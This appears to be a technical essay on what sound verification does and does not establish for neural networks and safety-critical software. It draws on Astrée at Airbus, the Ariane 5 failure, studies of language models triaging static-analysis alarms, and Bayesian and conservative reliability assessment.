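Murray's remedy adds a bound E on the rounding error and requires m > Lε + E. The bound holds for any order of addition, so the verifier doesn't need information about the order the computer uses. The stricter test rejects every false certificate the searches had found, but it also rejects more safe cases. For the digit network, the share of test images with a certificate fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, and using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised it to 32.95%. The method certified nothing with 16-bit arithmetic.

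Another option is to check the code that will actually run, which is the purpose of the eight tools in the NeuroCodeBench study. The benchmark includes 331 programs made from networks in the neural network verification competition. CBMC decided 80 of them correctly, and the other seven decided none. Engineers often have to choose between a verifier that can handle the network but analyses an idealised version of it and one that analyses the real code but seldom finishes.

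Rounding can also make a refuted verdict wrong. When Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C, the counterexamples to 2 of 208 refuted properties stopped working. The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount, so in principle it could have accepted both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers began requiring inputs to obey the limits exactly.

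### When the harm lies outside the property

A proof can be correct and apply to the deployed system but still fail to cover what goes wrong. For example, the robustness property that Szász and colleagues use requires a network to give every input near a sample the same label it gives the sample, but that label does not have to be right. A network that reads a picture of a 7 as a 1 satisfies the property if it also reads every slightly altered version as a 1. A network that labels every input "1" satisfies it for every sample.

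Murray's results show how common certified mistakes can be. On a particle-physics task with two classes and 500,000 test cases, the certifier passed 81.62% of the cases, but only 61.97% were both certified and correctly classified. The remaining 19.65% (about 98,000 cases, or nearly a quarter of those certified) had valid certificates for wrong answers. For the handwritten digits, the figure was only 0.34% of test images, because that network makes few mistakes.

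Engineers can avoid this by requiring the correct label instead of the network's own, but then somebody has to label each sample correctly. Nobody can do that for the inputs that arrive once the system is in use.

Proofs around sample inputs also leave inputs far from every sample untested. Images in the standard collection of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. If each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a proof covers changes of up to 0.05 in either direction, it covers at most a tenth of each pixel's range, and so at most 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images. Proofs for 10,000 test images together cover at most 10⁻⁷⁸⁰. Most of the rest are meaningless noise that no camera would produce, so this fraction greatly exaggerates the danger. But a new handwritten 7 will almost certainly differ from every test image by more than 0.05 in at least one pixel, and then none of the proofs applies to it.

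The results on test images are still useful as statistics. If the new images resemble the test images, the network will probably be robust on a similar share of them. An operator could also run a fast check such as Murray's, which takes only a few milliseconds, on each new input. That would show whether the answer is stable under small changes, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

Engineers who check ordinary software face the same limit. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas describe how Airbus ran the analyser Astrée on a flight program of about 200,000 lines and worked through its alarms until no false ones remained. Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. They write that proving the absence of these errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". A program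 could run without any such error and still send the wrong command to a control surface. Airbus was therefore also checking whether the software finishes its calculations in time, uses memory safely and keeps its rounding errors under control. Souyris and Delmas call meeting all of these goals only a first step.

Even the narrower proof depends on the information people enter. Astrée's users can supply facts about the program's surroundings, and Souyris and Delmas say the analysis is sound provided those facts are true. If an engineer enters too narrow a range for a sensor, a proof that the program has no errors won't cover every reading the aircraft gets.

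A safety case that describes a verifier as sound should also state the property checked, the version of the system and the assumptions. "A sound verifier passed the digit reader" includes none of these. A more useful claim would be: "For each of the 9,500 listed test images, version 3.2 of the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic with the stated rounding rules, gives the correct digit after any brightness change of up to 0.05 per pixel, assuming that version 1.4 of the verifier has no bug affecting these proofs." A reader can see from this that rotated digits and new images need other evidence, and that the check has to be run again if the operator switches to 16-bit arithmetic.

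## How to find out whether a failed check is a real fault

After an inconclusive verdict, engineers have no counterexample to run, so they have to work out whether the system is faulty or the check was too rough. It makes sense to try the most reliable methods first:

1. Search for a counterexample. If one turns up and is real, the engineers can stop analysing the alarm and fix the system.
2. If the search finds nothing, trace the alarm back to the place where the check lost precision.
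3. Refine the check there, for example by splitting a range of values into smaller pieces.
4. Rerun the check on the whole system, because one refinement can remove many alarms and one repair can reveal new ones.
5. Argue by hand only about the alarms that remain.

Hand arguments come last because no tool checks them.

### From 467 alarms to none

The Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas followed most of this process with Astrée, the analyser that looks for run-time errors, on their flight program, which has about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables. The program reads its sensors and computes commands at each clock tick. Each analysis took about six hours on a PC.

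The first run of Astrée produced 467 alarms. Each alarm gives the suspicious operation, the chain of function calls that leads to it, and the range of values that Astrée could not rule out. To investigate one, the engineers worked backwards through the variables that feed the operation and noted the range Astrée had computed for each. The source of the alarm is usually the point where a range suddenly becomes much wider for no good reason.

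Delmas and Souyris describe one such case in a companion paper on the same program, *Astrée*. Astrée flagged a subtraction whose result might be too large to store. Earlier in the calculation, a value lay between about -5,000 and 6,700. A small routine named SYNC widened this range to between -1 million and 1.4 million, and a second use widened it to the full range of the number format, about ±3.4 × 10³⁸.

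The cause was widening, a shortcut that analysers use for loops. The program can repeat its main loop 3.6 million times, and Astrée can't follow every pass separately. If a range keeps growing, Astrée replaces it with a much wider one that covers all later passes. Widening is sound but imprecise, and Astrée was using it too often on SYNC. None of the existing settings could change that, so Astrée's developers added one. With half as many widening steps, 327 alarms remained.

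Many of these were about a function that estimates values between the entries of a table. Its last step divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, C[i + 1] - C[i], which Astrée flagged as a possible division by zero. The engineers checked one of the tables and found that each entry exceeds the previous one by more than 1, so the division is safe.

Astrée missed this because it analysed all values of i together. Suppose the table holds 0, 10, 20 and 30. Then C[i] lies between 0 and 20, and C[i + 1] lies between 10 and 30. Subtracting the first range from the second gives anything from -10 to 30, which includes zero, although the real difference is always 10. Interval arithmetic failed on the absolute-value network for the same reason.

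The remedy was to add a hint to the code that makes Astrée analyse each value of i separately, which its users call partitioning. The difference is 10 - 0 for i = 0 and 20 - 10 for i = 1, and it is never zero. The hint cannot hide a fault, because the separate cases still cover every value of i.

The engineers first tried the hint on a tiny program that contained only the interpolation code, with input ranges copied from the full analysis, because analyzing it is much faster. Success on such an extract is encouraging but not conclusive, since Astrée occasionally raises an alarm on the full program that it doesn't raise on the extract. In this case, the hint worked on both. It removed every alarm in the interpolation function and many in later calculations that use the function's results, leaving 11 alarms.

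Some of the 11 failed checks were real faults. One statement added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. The C standard leaves the behavior in this case to the compiler. Most compilers do what the programmer probably wanted, so the statement may never have caused trouble, but it did violate the property Astrée was checking. Rewriting one of the constants fixes it.

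Another genuine alarm was for a division by the sum of two hardware readings. The code checks that both readings are at least 25 just before the division, but it reads them again when it divides. The readings can change at any moment, so both could be zero by then. Someone skimming the code might well see the check and dismiss the alarm.

The engineers eventually removed every false alarm on this program, but they needed help from the tool's developers. They also needed that help with a second Airbus program, which passes data between different formats. The engineers had established that a table index in that program never exceeds 1,118, but Astrée allowed values up to 1,458. Partitioning tightened the bound, but the alarm remained until the developers improved Astrée itself. A team without that help would have had to rely on a hand argument.

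### One alarm can hide another

Astrée's users have to resolve every alarm, including the ones that look harmless, because of what Astrée assumes after an error. Souyris and Delmas give a two-line example in which X is a whole number between 0 and 10:

- Y = 1/X
- Z = 1/X

Both lines fail if X is 0, but Astrée raises an alarm only on the first. It assumes that the program stops there when X is 0, so X must be between 1 and 10 when the second line runs. If an engineer protects only the first division, the next run of Astrée will raise an alarm on the second line. If the engineer wrongly dismisses the first alarm, Astrée won't raise one on the second division.

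The assumption does not make Astrée unsound. In any run that contains an error, nothing has gone wrong before the first error, so Astrée's ranges still cover the run at that point, and Astrée raises an alarm there. If all the alarms are false, no run has a first error, and so no run has any error. But if a single alarm is real, the absence of alarms later in the program does not rule out further errors in the runs where that error happens.

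The hidden fault may look unrelated to the alarm. Delmas and Souyris describe a program that writes a zero into position i of a four-element array, where i can be as large as 10, and then divides by a variable x that equals 1. Astrée warns about the write but not about the division. When the program runs, writing past the end of the array can overwrite x with the zero, so an engineer who dismisses the warning as minor can miss a division by zero.

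Later versions of Astrée sometimes assume that the program keeps running after an error. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) explains that after a signed integer overflow, Astrée reports the error and, by default, continues with the wrapped-around value. Programmers sometimes let integers overflow on purpose, so an analyser that assumed the program stopped there could miss a worse error later on. Before leaving any alarm open, an engineer therefore needs to know what the tool assumes after that type of error.

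### When a hand argument is wrong

Souyris and Delmas call the manual analysis of alarms "error-prone and time-consuming". The best-known example of such an error destroyed the first Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to the unit that measured its orientation and movement. The unit's software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The number was too big, the conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would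 go.

Engineers had analysed every operation that could raise this type of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal velocity variable, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had concluded that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, which built up much less horizontal velocity early in its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The source code gave no reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the project had so much documentation that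 the assumption behind this choice was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

The engineers were in the same position as someone with seven alarms from a sound analyser like Astrée, although their seven variables did not come from one. They fixed four and dismissed three with an argument that nobody tested. The Board concluded that feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data into the unit would have exposed the failure. Writing down the fact that a hand argument relies on, such as the highest horizontal velocity the rocket can reach, makes the argument much easier to test, and easier to reopen when the software moves to a new rocket.

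### Letting a language model dismiss alarms

Developers increasingly ask language models to sort real faults from false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 warnings about Android drivers, the programs through which a phone's operating system controls its hardware. Earlier investigations had established that 40 of the warnings were real bugs and 160 were false alarms.

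The researchers compared four set-ups, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. BugLens leads the model through a structured analysis of each warning. Codex, a general coding agent, could search the operating system's source code. The researchers also ran a version of Codex with instructions to avoid missing bugs. In their own system, EVIDENT, the model prepares the analysis but a sound analyser makes the decision.

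| Method | Who decides | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | Model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | Model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | Model | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT | Sound analyser | 102 | 0 |

BugLens has higher overall accuracy than EVIDENT, at 76.5% to 71.0%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a hidden bug lowers it no more than a false alarm that stays on the list.

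One of the bugs shows how convincing a wrong dismissal can be. The driver rejects any count above 16 before it fills a 16-element array, so the code looks safe. But the count is a signed 64-bit number, so a user can supply -(2³² - 17). That value passes the check, then becomes 17 when the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable, and the driver writes past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

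EVIDENT has the model write a small program that sets up the driver code around the warning, so that the analyser does not have to deal with the whole operating system. This program might leave out the inputs that trigger the bug, for instance by restricting the count to values between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore lets every relevant number take any value its type allows, and it checks that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation.

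When Li and colleagues removed these restrictions and let the model choose the input values, the system dismissed nine real bugs, eight of them because the model had chosen too narrow a range. In another test, they kept EVIDENT's set-up but gave GPT-5.5 the analyser's results and let it make the final decision. GPT-5.5 dismissed four real bugs and removed four fewer false alarms than the analyser did on its own.

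EVIDENT dismissed none of the 40 real bugs in its test, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it never will. A method that dismisses 7% of real bugs would have about a 5% chance of dismissing none in an independent sample of 40, and these 40 were hardly independent, since 39 came from the same bug detector. The checks on the model's program also cover only particular mistakes, so others could get through.

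Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, of which 105 were real bugs. The best method removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, but also dismissed 12 to 25% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues suggest that the version they recommend could replace at least one round of human review "without compromising reliability". That is hard to accept, because this version dismissed 14% of the real bugs. Using it may be worthwhile for a company that wants to find more bugs per hour, but not for one that wants to claim its software has none.

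A team also cannot assume that a published error rate will hold for its own code. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four sets of warnings that the models had not seen before. The best model's F1 score ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and here it falls when a model dismisses real warnings or keeps false ones. Having models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, mostly did not help.

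A second model may not be a good safeguard either. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions to review, together with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. A dismissal also assures the reader that the code is safe, so a model that reads the reasons for it may accept them too easily. Having the model verify each note separately before the review recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model.

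An unsound filter removes the guarantee of the sound check before it. The proof that a program has no errors requires every alarm to be false, and the filter can dismiss alarms that are real. Suppose a sound analyser raises alarms for all ten real faults in a program, and engineers fix every real fault that the filter leaves on the list. If the filter has a 27.5% chance of dismissing each real fault, the rate for the more cautious version of Codex, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get fixed is 0.725¹⁰, or about 4%.

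Models can still do much of the work without weakening the guarantee, as long as their mistakes only waste time. They can rank the alarms to investigate, generate possible counterexamples for engineers to run, or write partitioning hints for the analyser. If their output is wrong, the alarm stays on the list.

### Trying again until the check passes

Airbus kept adjusting Astrée and running it again until the false alarms were gone. In many fields this would be misconduct. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls it "unscientific and objectionable" for companies to retest a drug sample until it passes and then disregard the failures without scientific justification.

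The difference is in how often each kind of check passes something it should fail. Suppose a statistical test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time. After n independent attempts, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

1 - 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. Changing the system between attempts does not help if the changes leave it unsafe. A developer who submits twenty unsafe versions, one after another, has the same 64% chance of getting one through.

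A sound check never wrongly passes a system, however many attempts the engineers make. They can change the settings, add hints, rewrite the code or retrain the network between attempts. If the hundredth attempt gives a proof, the 99 earlier failures do not weaken it.

Statistical tests need rules about repetition. The FDA wants companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and to report every result unless they find a laboratory error. It also warns against using an average to hide failures. If a drug must contain between 90 and 110% of the stated dose and three tests give 80, 85 and 105%, the average is an acceptable 90%, though two of the three tests failed. Another option is to make each attempt stricter. A team that plans up to twenty attempts can keep the total chance of a wrong pass below 5% by using a test that wrongly passes an unsafe system at most 0.25% of the time.

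Real tools are not perfectly sound, so the more tools and settings a team tries, the more likely it is to hit a bug that produces a false proof. In the study of eight verifiers for C code, PeSCo returned a wrong "safe" for ten programs. A team that ran all eight tools and accepted any "safe" verdict would have accepted all ten mistakes, even though none of the other seven tools made them.

Engineers also have to keep the property the same. If they narrow the allowed range of a sensor until the check passes, the proof is valid but covers fewer situations, which is how the model-written programs without EVIDENT's restrictions hid real bugs. Changing the system is legitimate, but it can damage things the check does not cover. For example, a network retrained until it passes a robustness check may recognise fewer images correctly, so engineers need to repeat their other tests on the new version.

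## How much a failed check should raise the estimate of danger

Sometimes engineers run out of time or ideas and the verdict is still inconclusive. That result carries some information, because every unsafe system fails a sound check and only some safe systems do. ("Unsafe" here just means that the system violates the checked property.)

Suppose a company has 10,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe, and runs them all through a sound check that returns either "proved" or "inconclusive". All 100 unsafe systems fail. If 20% of the 9,900 safe systems also fail, that adds 1,980 false alarms, for a total of 2,080 failures. For a system chosen at random, a failed check therefore raises the probability that it is unsafe from 1% to 4.8%.

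Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any numbers. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the system is unsafe, and let f be the false alarm rate, meaning the share of safe systems that fail. A system can fail by being unsafe, which has probability p, or by being safe and raising a false alarm, which has probability (1 - p)f. The probability that a failed system is unsafe is the first of these divided by their sum:

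P(unsafe | failed) = p / (p + (1 - p)f).

If the estimated probability of danger is 1% before the check, a failure raises it to about 50% when the false alarm rate is 1%, 4.8% when the rate is 20%, and 1.1% when the rate is 90%. The increase is so small at 90% because the check rejects most systems whether or not they are dangerous.

The pattern is easier to see in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and a failed check multiplies the odds by 1/f. That factor is 100 when f is 1%, 5 when f is 20%, and only about 1.1 when f is 90%. If a safety case reports a failed check without estimating f, the reader can't tell how much to raise the estimate of danger.

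### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the engineers then search for a counterexample, using a method that finds one in 90% of unsafe systems. If they find a genuine one, the property is refuted and there is nothing left to estimate. If they find none, only the unsafe systems that the search misses are still in play. For the company above, that leaves 10 unsafe systems and 1,980 safe ones, so the probability drops to 0.5%. With s for the chance that the search finds a violation when there is one, the formula becomes

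P(unsafe | failed, nothing found) = p(1 - s) / (p(1 - s) + (1 - p)f).

| False alarm rate f | After the failed check | After the search also finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the final estimate is 0.5%, half of the 1% that the engineers started with. The search alone would have lowered the estimate to 0.1%, and the failed check raised it from there to 0.5%. Together they lower the estimate whenever the search's miss rate, 1 - s, is smaller than the check's false alarm rate.

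The calculation does not require the check and the search to be independent, because the check fails every unsafe system, however well hidden its violation is, and the search never finds a genuine counterexample in a safe one. But the search's 90% chance of finding a violation has to hold for violations that could have survived all the earlier work on the system. A violation's chance of being found now is rarely independent of its having survived, because earlier tests tend to remove the violations that are easy to find.

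Suppose that 90% of unsafe systems have an easy violation, which the search finds 99% of the time, and 10% have a hard one, which it finds 9% of the time. The search then finds 90% of violations overall. Now suppose that earlier tests have removed all the easy violations, and that p is still 1% with only hard ones remaining. The search would find only 9% of these, so finding nothing would barely lower the estimate, leaving it at 4.4% rather than the 0.5% implied by the 90% average.

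Running the search again does not solve this. Even with no earlier tests, about 91% of the violations that the first search misses are hard ones, so a second run would find only 17% of those missed. An engineer who assumed the second run would find 90% of them would be far too confident.

Real faults can be very hard to find. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhou and colleagues built networks to test verifiers and kept only the planted counterexamples that a strong attack had missed, so their networks are an extreme case.

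Engineers also risk counting one search twice. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN look for counterexamples themselves, so an inconclusive verdict from one of them already reflects a search that found nothing. If the engineers then run a similar attack, the verifier's search will already have ruled out most of the counterexamples the attack could have found.

### Where the numbers could come from

A team can measure f by running the check on systems it knows to be safe. The competition cases that Manino made from logic puzzles allow this. On those cases, PyRAT's false alarm rate was 82%, while α,β-CROWN's was zero. A rate measured on puzzles may also be a poor guide to the rate on a real network.

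Measuring the false alarm rate on a real system is circular, because it requires knowing which undecided cases are safe. For the wide CIFAR-10 network with 60.28% of its images proved and 14.33% undecided, the rate is 14.33/74.61, or 19%, if all the undecided images satisfy the property. If they all violate it, the rate is zero. A team could narrow this range by running a slower, more precise verifier on a random sample of the undecided images.

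The rate also changes when developers train systems to pass the check. A safe network trained to have tight bounds seldom fails, so a failure is stronger evidence of a violation. If training cuts f from 20% to 1% and p stays at 1%, a team that still uses the old rate will report a 4.8% chance of a violation instead of 50%. A team that trains a network against an attack but still uses the old s will also underestimate the danger, because the counterexamples that remain are mostly ones the attack misses.

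The power of a search is hard to measure even without such training. SuperSimple found 85% of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but that figure is not an estimate of s, because nobody knows how many violations both tools missed.

The prior p is the most disputed number. One source is the record of earlier systems that the same team built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out what such a record is worth. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the assessor started with no opinion about its success rate, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is

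(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten safe systems, the chance that the eleventh is safe is 11/12, which makes p about 8%. Getting p down to 1% would take 98 safe systems in a row. With p at 8% and f at 20%, a failed check raises the probability of a violation to 31%, compared with 4.8% when p was 1%.

Even this is probably optimistic, since it treats the new system as one more of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. They ask whether building software to land an aircraft is similar to building software to fly one, and if so, how similar. The same question comes up when a developer uses the record of one AI model as evidence about a larger one.

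Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found little improvement. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such data, engineers can't say how far a real tool falls short of the perfect soundness assumed in the formulas above.

The 2011 article reports that some practitioners its authors respect would rather not put probabilities on design faults, because they consider such numbers a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. The article answers that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a calculation is useful if it exposes weak grounds for confidence.

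A single figure can hide how little an assessor knows. Suppose the assessor can only defend a p between 1% and 8% and an f between 5% and 20%. The probability of a violation after an inconclusive verdict is then between about 5% and 65%, so reporting only the 5% would be misleading.

### How much testing can make up for a weak prior

So far we have treated a system as either safe or unsafe, but operators also care how often it will fail. A violation that occurs once in a million years may be tolerable. The obvious way to measure the failure rate is to run the system under realistic conditions and count the failures.

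Littlewood and Strigini show how little this can establish. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of lasting as long again. A common requirement for aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show even odds of surviving a billion hours, a system would have to be tested for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

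An assessor with a more favourable prior needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, the assessor wants a 50% chance, after a 1,000-hour test, that a system will survive a million hours. One prior that achieves this already gives a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points. If a failed check undermines a prior like that, a test of the same length can't restore much of the lost confidence.

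The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows how experts have handled such a mixture of evidence. This software shuts down the reactor in an emergency. According to Littlewood, engineers examined it with a static analysis tool called MALPAS, in the largest exercise of its type up to then, but they could not analyse some of the more complex code. They also tested the software intensively, though the tests did not match the mix of demands it would meet in operation.

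The original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The experts agreed, by informal judgement, that the evidence didn't support this but did support one in 1,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough. Littlewood notes that it is often hard to tell how far different kinds of evidence depend on each other, and so how much confidence a clean analysis should add to a clean test.

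### Programs that may be perfect

Sizewell B has a second protection system, which is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to calculate the risk for such pairs.

Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Nobody would believe that A has no faults, so engineers estimate its probability of failing on a demand, P_A. B may be simple enough to be "possibly perfect", which means that it may never have a critical failure, however long it runs. P_B is the probability that it is not perfect. The argument then takes three steps:

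1. The reactor is in danger only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, this can't happen.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.

The probability that both fail is therefore at most P_A × P_B.

Multiplying like this would be wrong for two ordinary programs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. But whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one input to the next, so when A fails on a difficult input, B is exactly as likely to be perfect as it was before.

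An assessor's doubts about A and B can still be linked. If A fails in testing because the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B may have the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults that the two share:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + P_A × P_B.

Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

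A failed check on B raises P_B and, through the formula, the bound for the whole system. Suppose the property covers every critical failure that B could have, and the verdict is "inconclusive". If the check has a false alarm rate of 20%, P_B rises from 1% to 4.8% and the bound from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. With a false alarm rate of 1%, P_B rises to 50% and the bound to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, 25 times its original value. If the verdict is "refuted", Littlewood and Rushby consider the claim of perfection destroyed and say that engineers must replace B. Until they do, the claim for the system rests on A alone, at 10⁻³.

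The weak point is P_B itself. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for highly assured software, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, also object that an assessor's beliefs about A and B will not be independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid this problem by using confidence levels. If an assessor is 95% sure that P_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that P_B is below 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that P_A × P_B is below 10⁻⁸, however the two doubts are related.

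### Starting from the worst prior

Another response to the dispute over priors is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that agrees with the few beliefs somebody can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars.

Their assessor has one main belief, which is that with probability θ the car's rate of fatal accidents per mile is at most ε, the developer's engineering goal. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most b, a looser limit. After n miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence in this claim is at least

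θ(1 - ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 - ε)ⁿ + (1 - θ)(1 - b)ⁿ).

This is Bayes' rule with only two kinds of car. In the worst prior, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, with a rate of exactly ε. A car that misses it has a rate just above b, which makes it as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one.

For b, Zhao and colleagues use the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and they set the goal, ε, a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver, while one who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million. A classical statistical test, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

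The formula can also give the extra distance required after a failed check. Suppose a sound check fails every car that misses the goal and 20% of the cars that meet it. If a car fails, the first assessor's θ falls from 90% to 64%, and the required distance rises by 149 million miles, from 69 million to 218 million. The increase would be the same for the second assessor. The failure divides either assessor's odds that the car meets the goal by five, and under the worst prior it takes 149 million fatality-free miles to multiply them by five again.

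The main objection is that the method is cautious about everything except θ, which someone still has to choose. In this example, raising θ from 10% to 90% cuts the required testing by a factor of seven. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, accept that the stated beliefs can strongly influence the result and that obtaining them needs more work. An overconfident assessor will get an overconfident answer, which may look more objective than it is because it comes from a theorem.

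The method removes assumptions that nobody meant to make. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure to conclude that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. When Salako and Muhammad kept only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of the failure probability, and took the worst prior that matched them, the requirement rose to 46,861 demands. The shorter test had seemed strong mostly because of the exact shape of the prior, which an assessor would struggle to justify.

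The same approach shows how poorly evidence can carry over from one version of a system to the next. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and then receives a major update. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it still needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met the engineering goal but knows the new one only by comparison with the old.

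Another objection is that, once failures have occurred, the worst prior depends on the data, so an assessor cannot choose it in advance. Salako and Muhammad (2026) concede this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, but reply that the assessor could still have held such a prior in advance, because it is consistent with the stated beliefs, so the doubts it leads to are legitimate.

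Salako and Muhammad's own results show that these doubts can be extreme. They consider a monitor that can make two kinds of error, braking when it shouldn't and failing to brake when it should. If the assessor knows which kind occurred, a single error can reduce confidence to zero permanently, because the worst prior allows for an adequate monitor that almost never makes that kind of error. If the record says only that "a failure" occurred, a finite number of further successes restores confidence. Salako and Muhammad call this more favourable conclusion from a vaguer record dangerously optimistic. An assessor can avoid the permanent loss of confidence by assuming a minimum rate for each kind of error, but must justify that assumption too.

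## Claiming safety for the part that passed

A check that splits the input space into pieces may prove the property in almost all of them and fail to settle only a few. If it reports a single verdict for the whole system, that verdict is "inconclusive" and the report omits the successful proofs. Engineers who keep the verdict for each piece can still claim that the system satisfies the property whenever its input lies in a proved piece.

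For learned components, a claim about every input may be unachievable anyway. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that any machine learning model for a real application is "possibly perfect", because failures are too easy to find. They recommend statistical guarantees instead. A conditional claim can provide a statistical guarantee if engineers also know how often inputs fall outside the proved pieces and how often the system fails on those inputs.

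### Ten thousand regions

Suppose a car's braking controller is a neural network with two inputs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. The property to be checked is that the network never commands less braking than a formula requires for that distance and speed. Engineers divide the inputs into 10,000 regions, each covering a small range of distances and speeds. They draw the boundaries so that one input in 10,000 falls in each region, which requires the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the controller receives in use.

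A sound check proves the property in 9,700 regions, is inconclusive in 300 and refutes it in none. Every possible violation therefore lies in the 300 unresolved regions, which together receive 3% of the inputs. Even if the controller failed on all of those inputs, its overall failure probability would be only 3%. ("Failure" here means violating the property.)

Testing can bring this figure down. Let q be the probability that the controller fails on an input from the unresolved regions. If engineers draw n inputs from these regions at random, following the operational profile, the chance that none of them fails is (1 - q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound on q is about 0.001, and the bound for the whole system is

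0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00003,

or one failure in about 33,000 inputs.

Without the check, reaching the same bound would take about 100,000 failure-free tests drawn from the whole profile. About 97,000 of them would fall in regions where a proof already rules out failure, and only about 3,000 in the rest.

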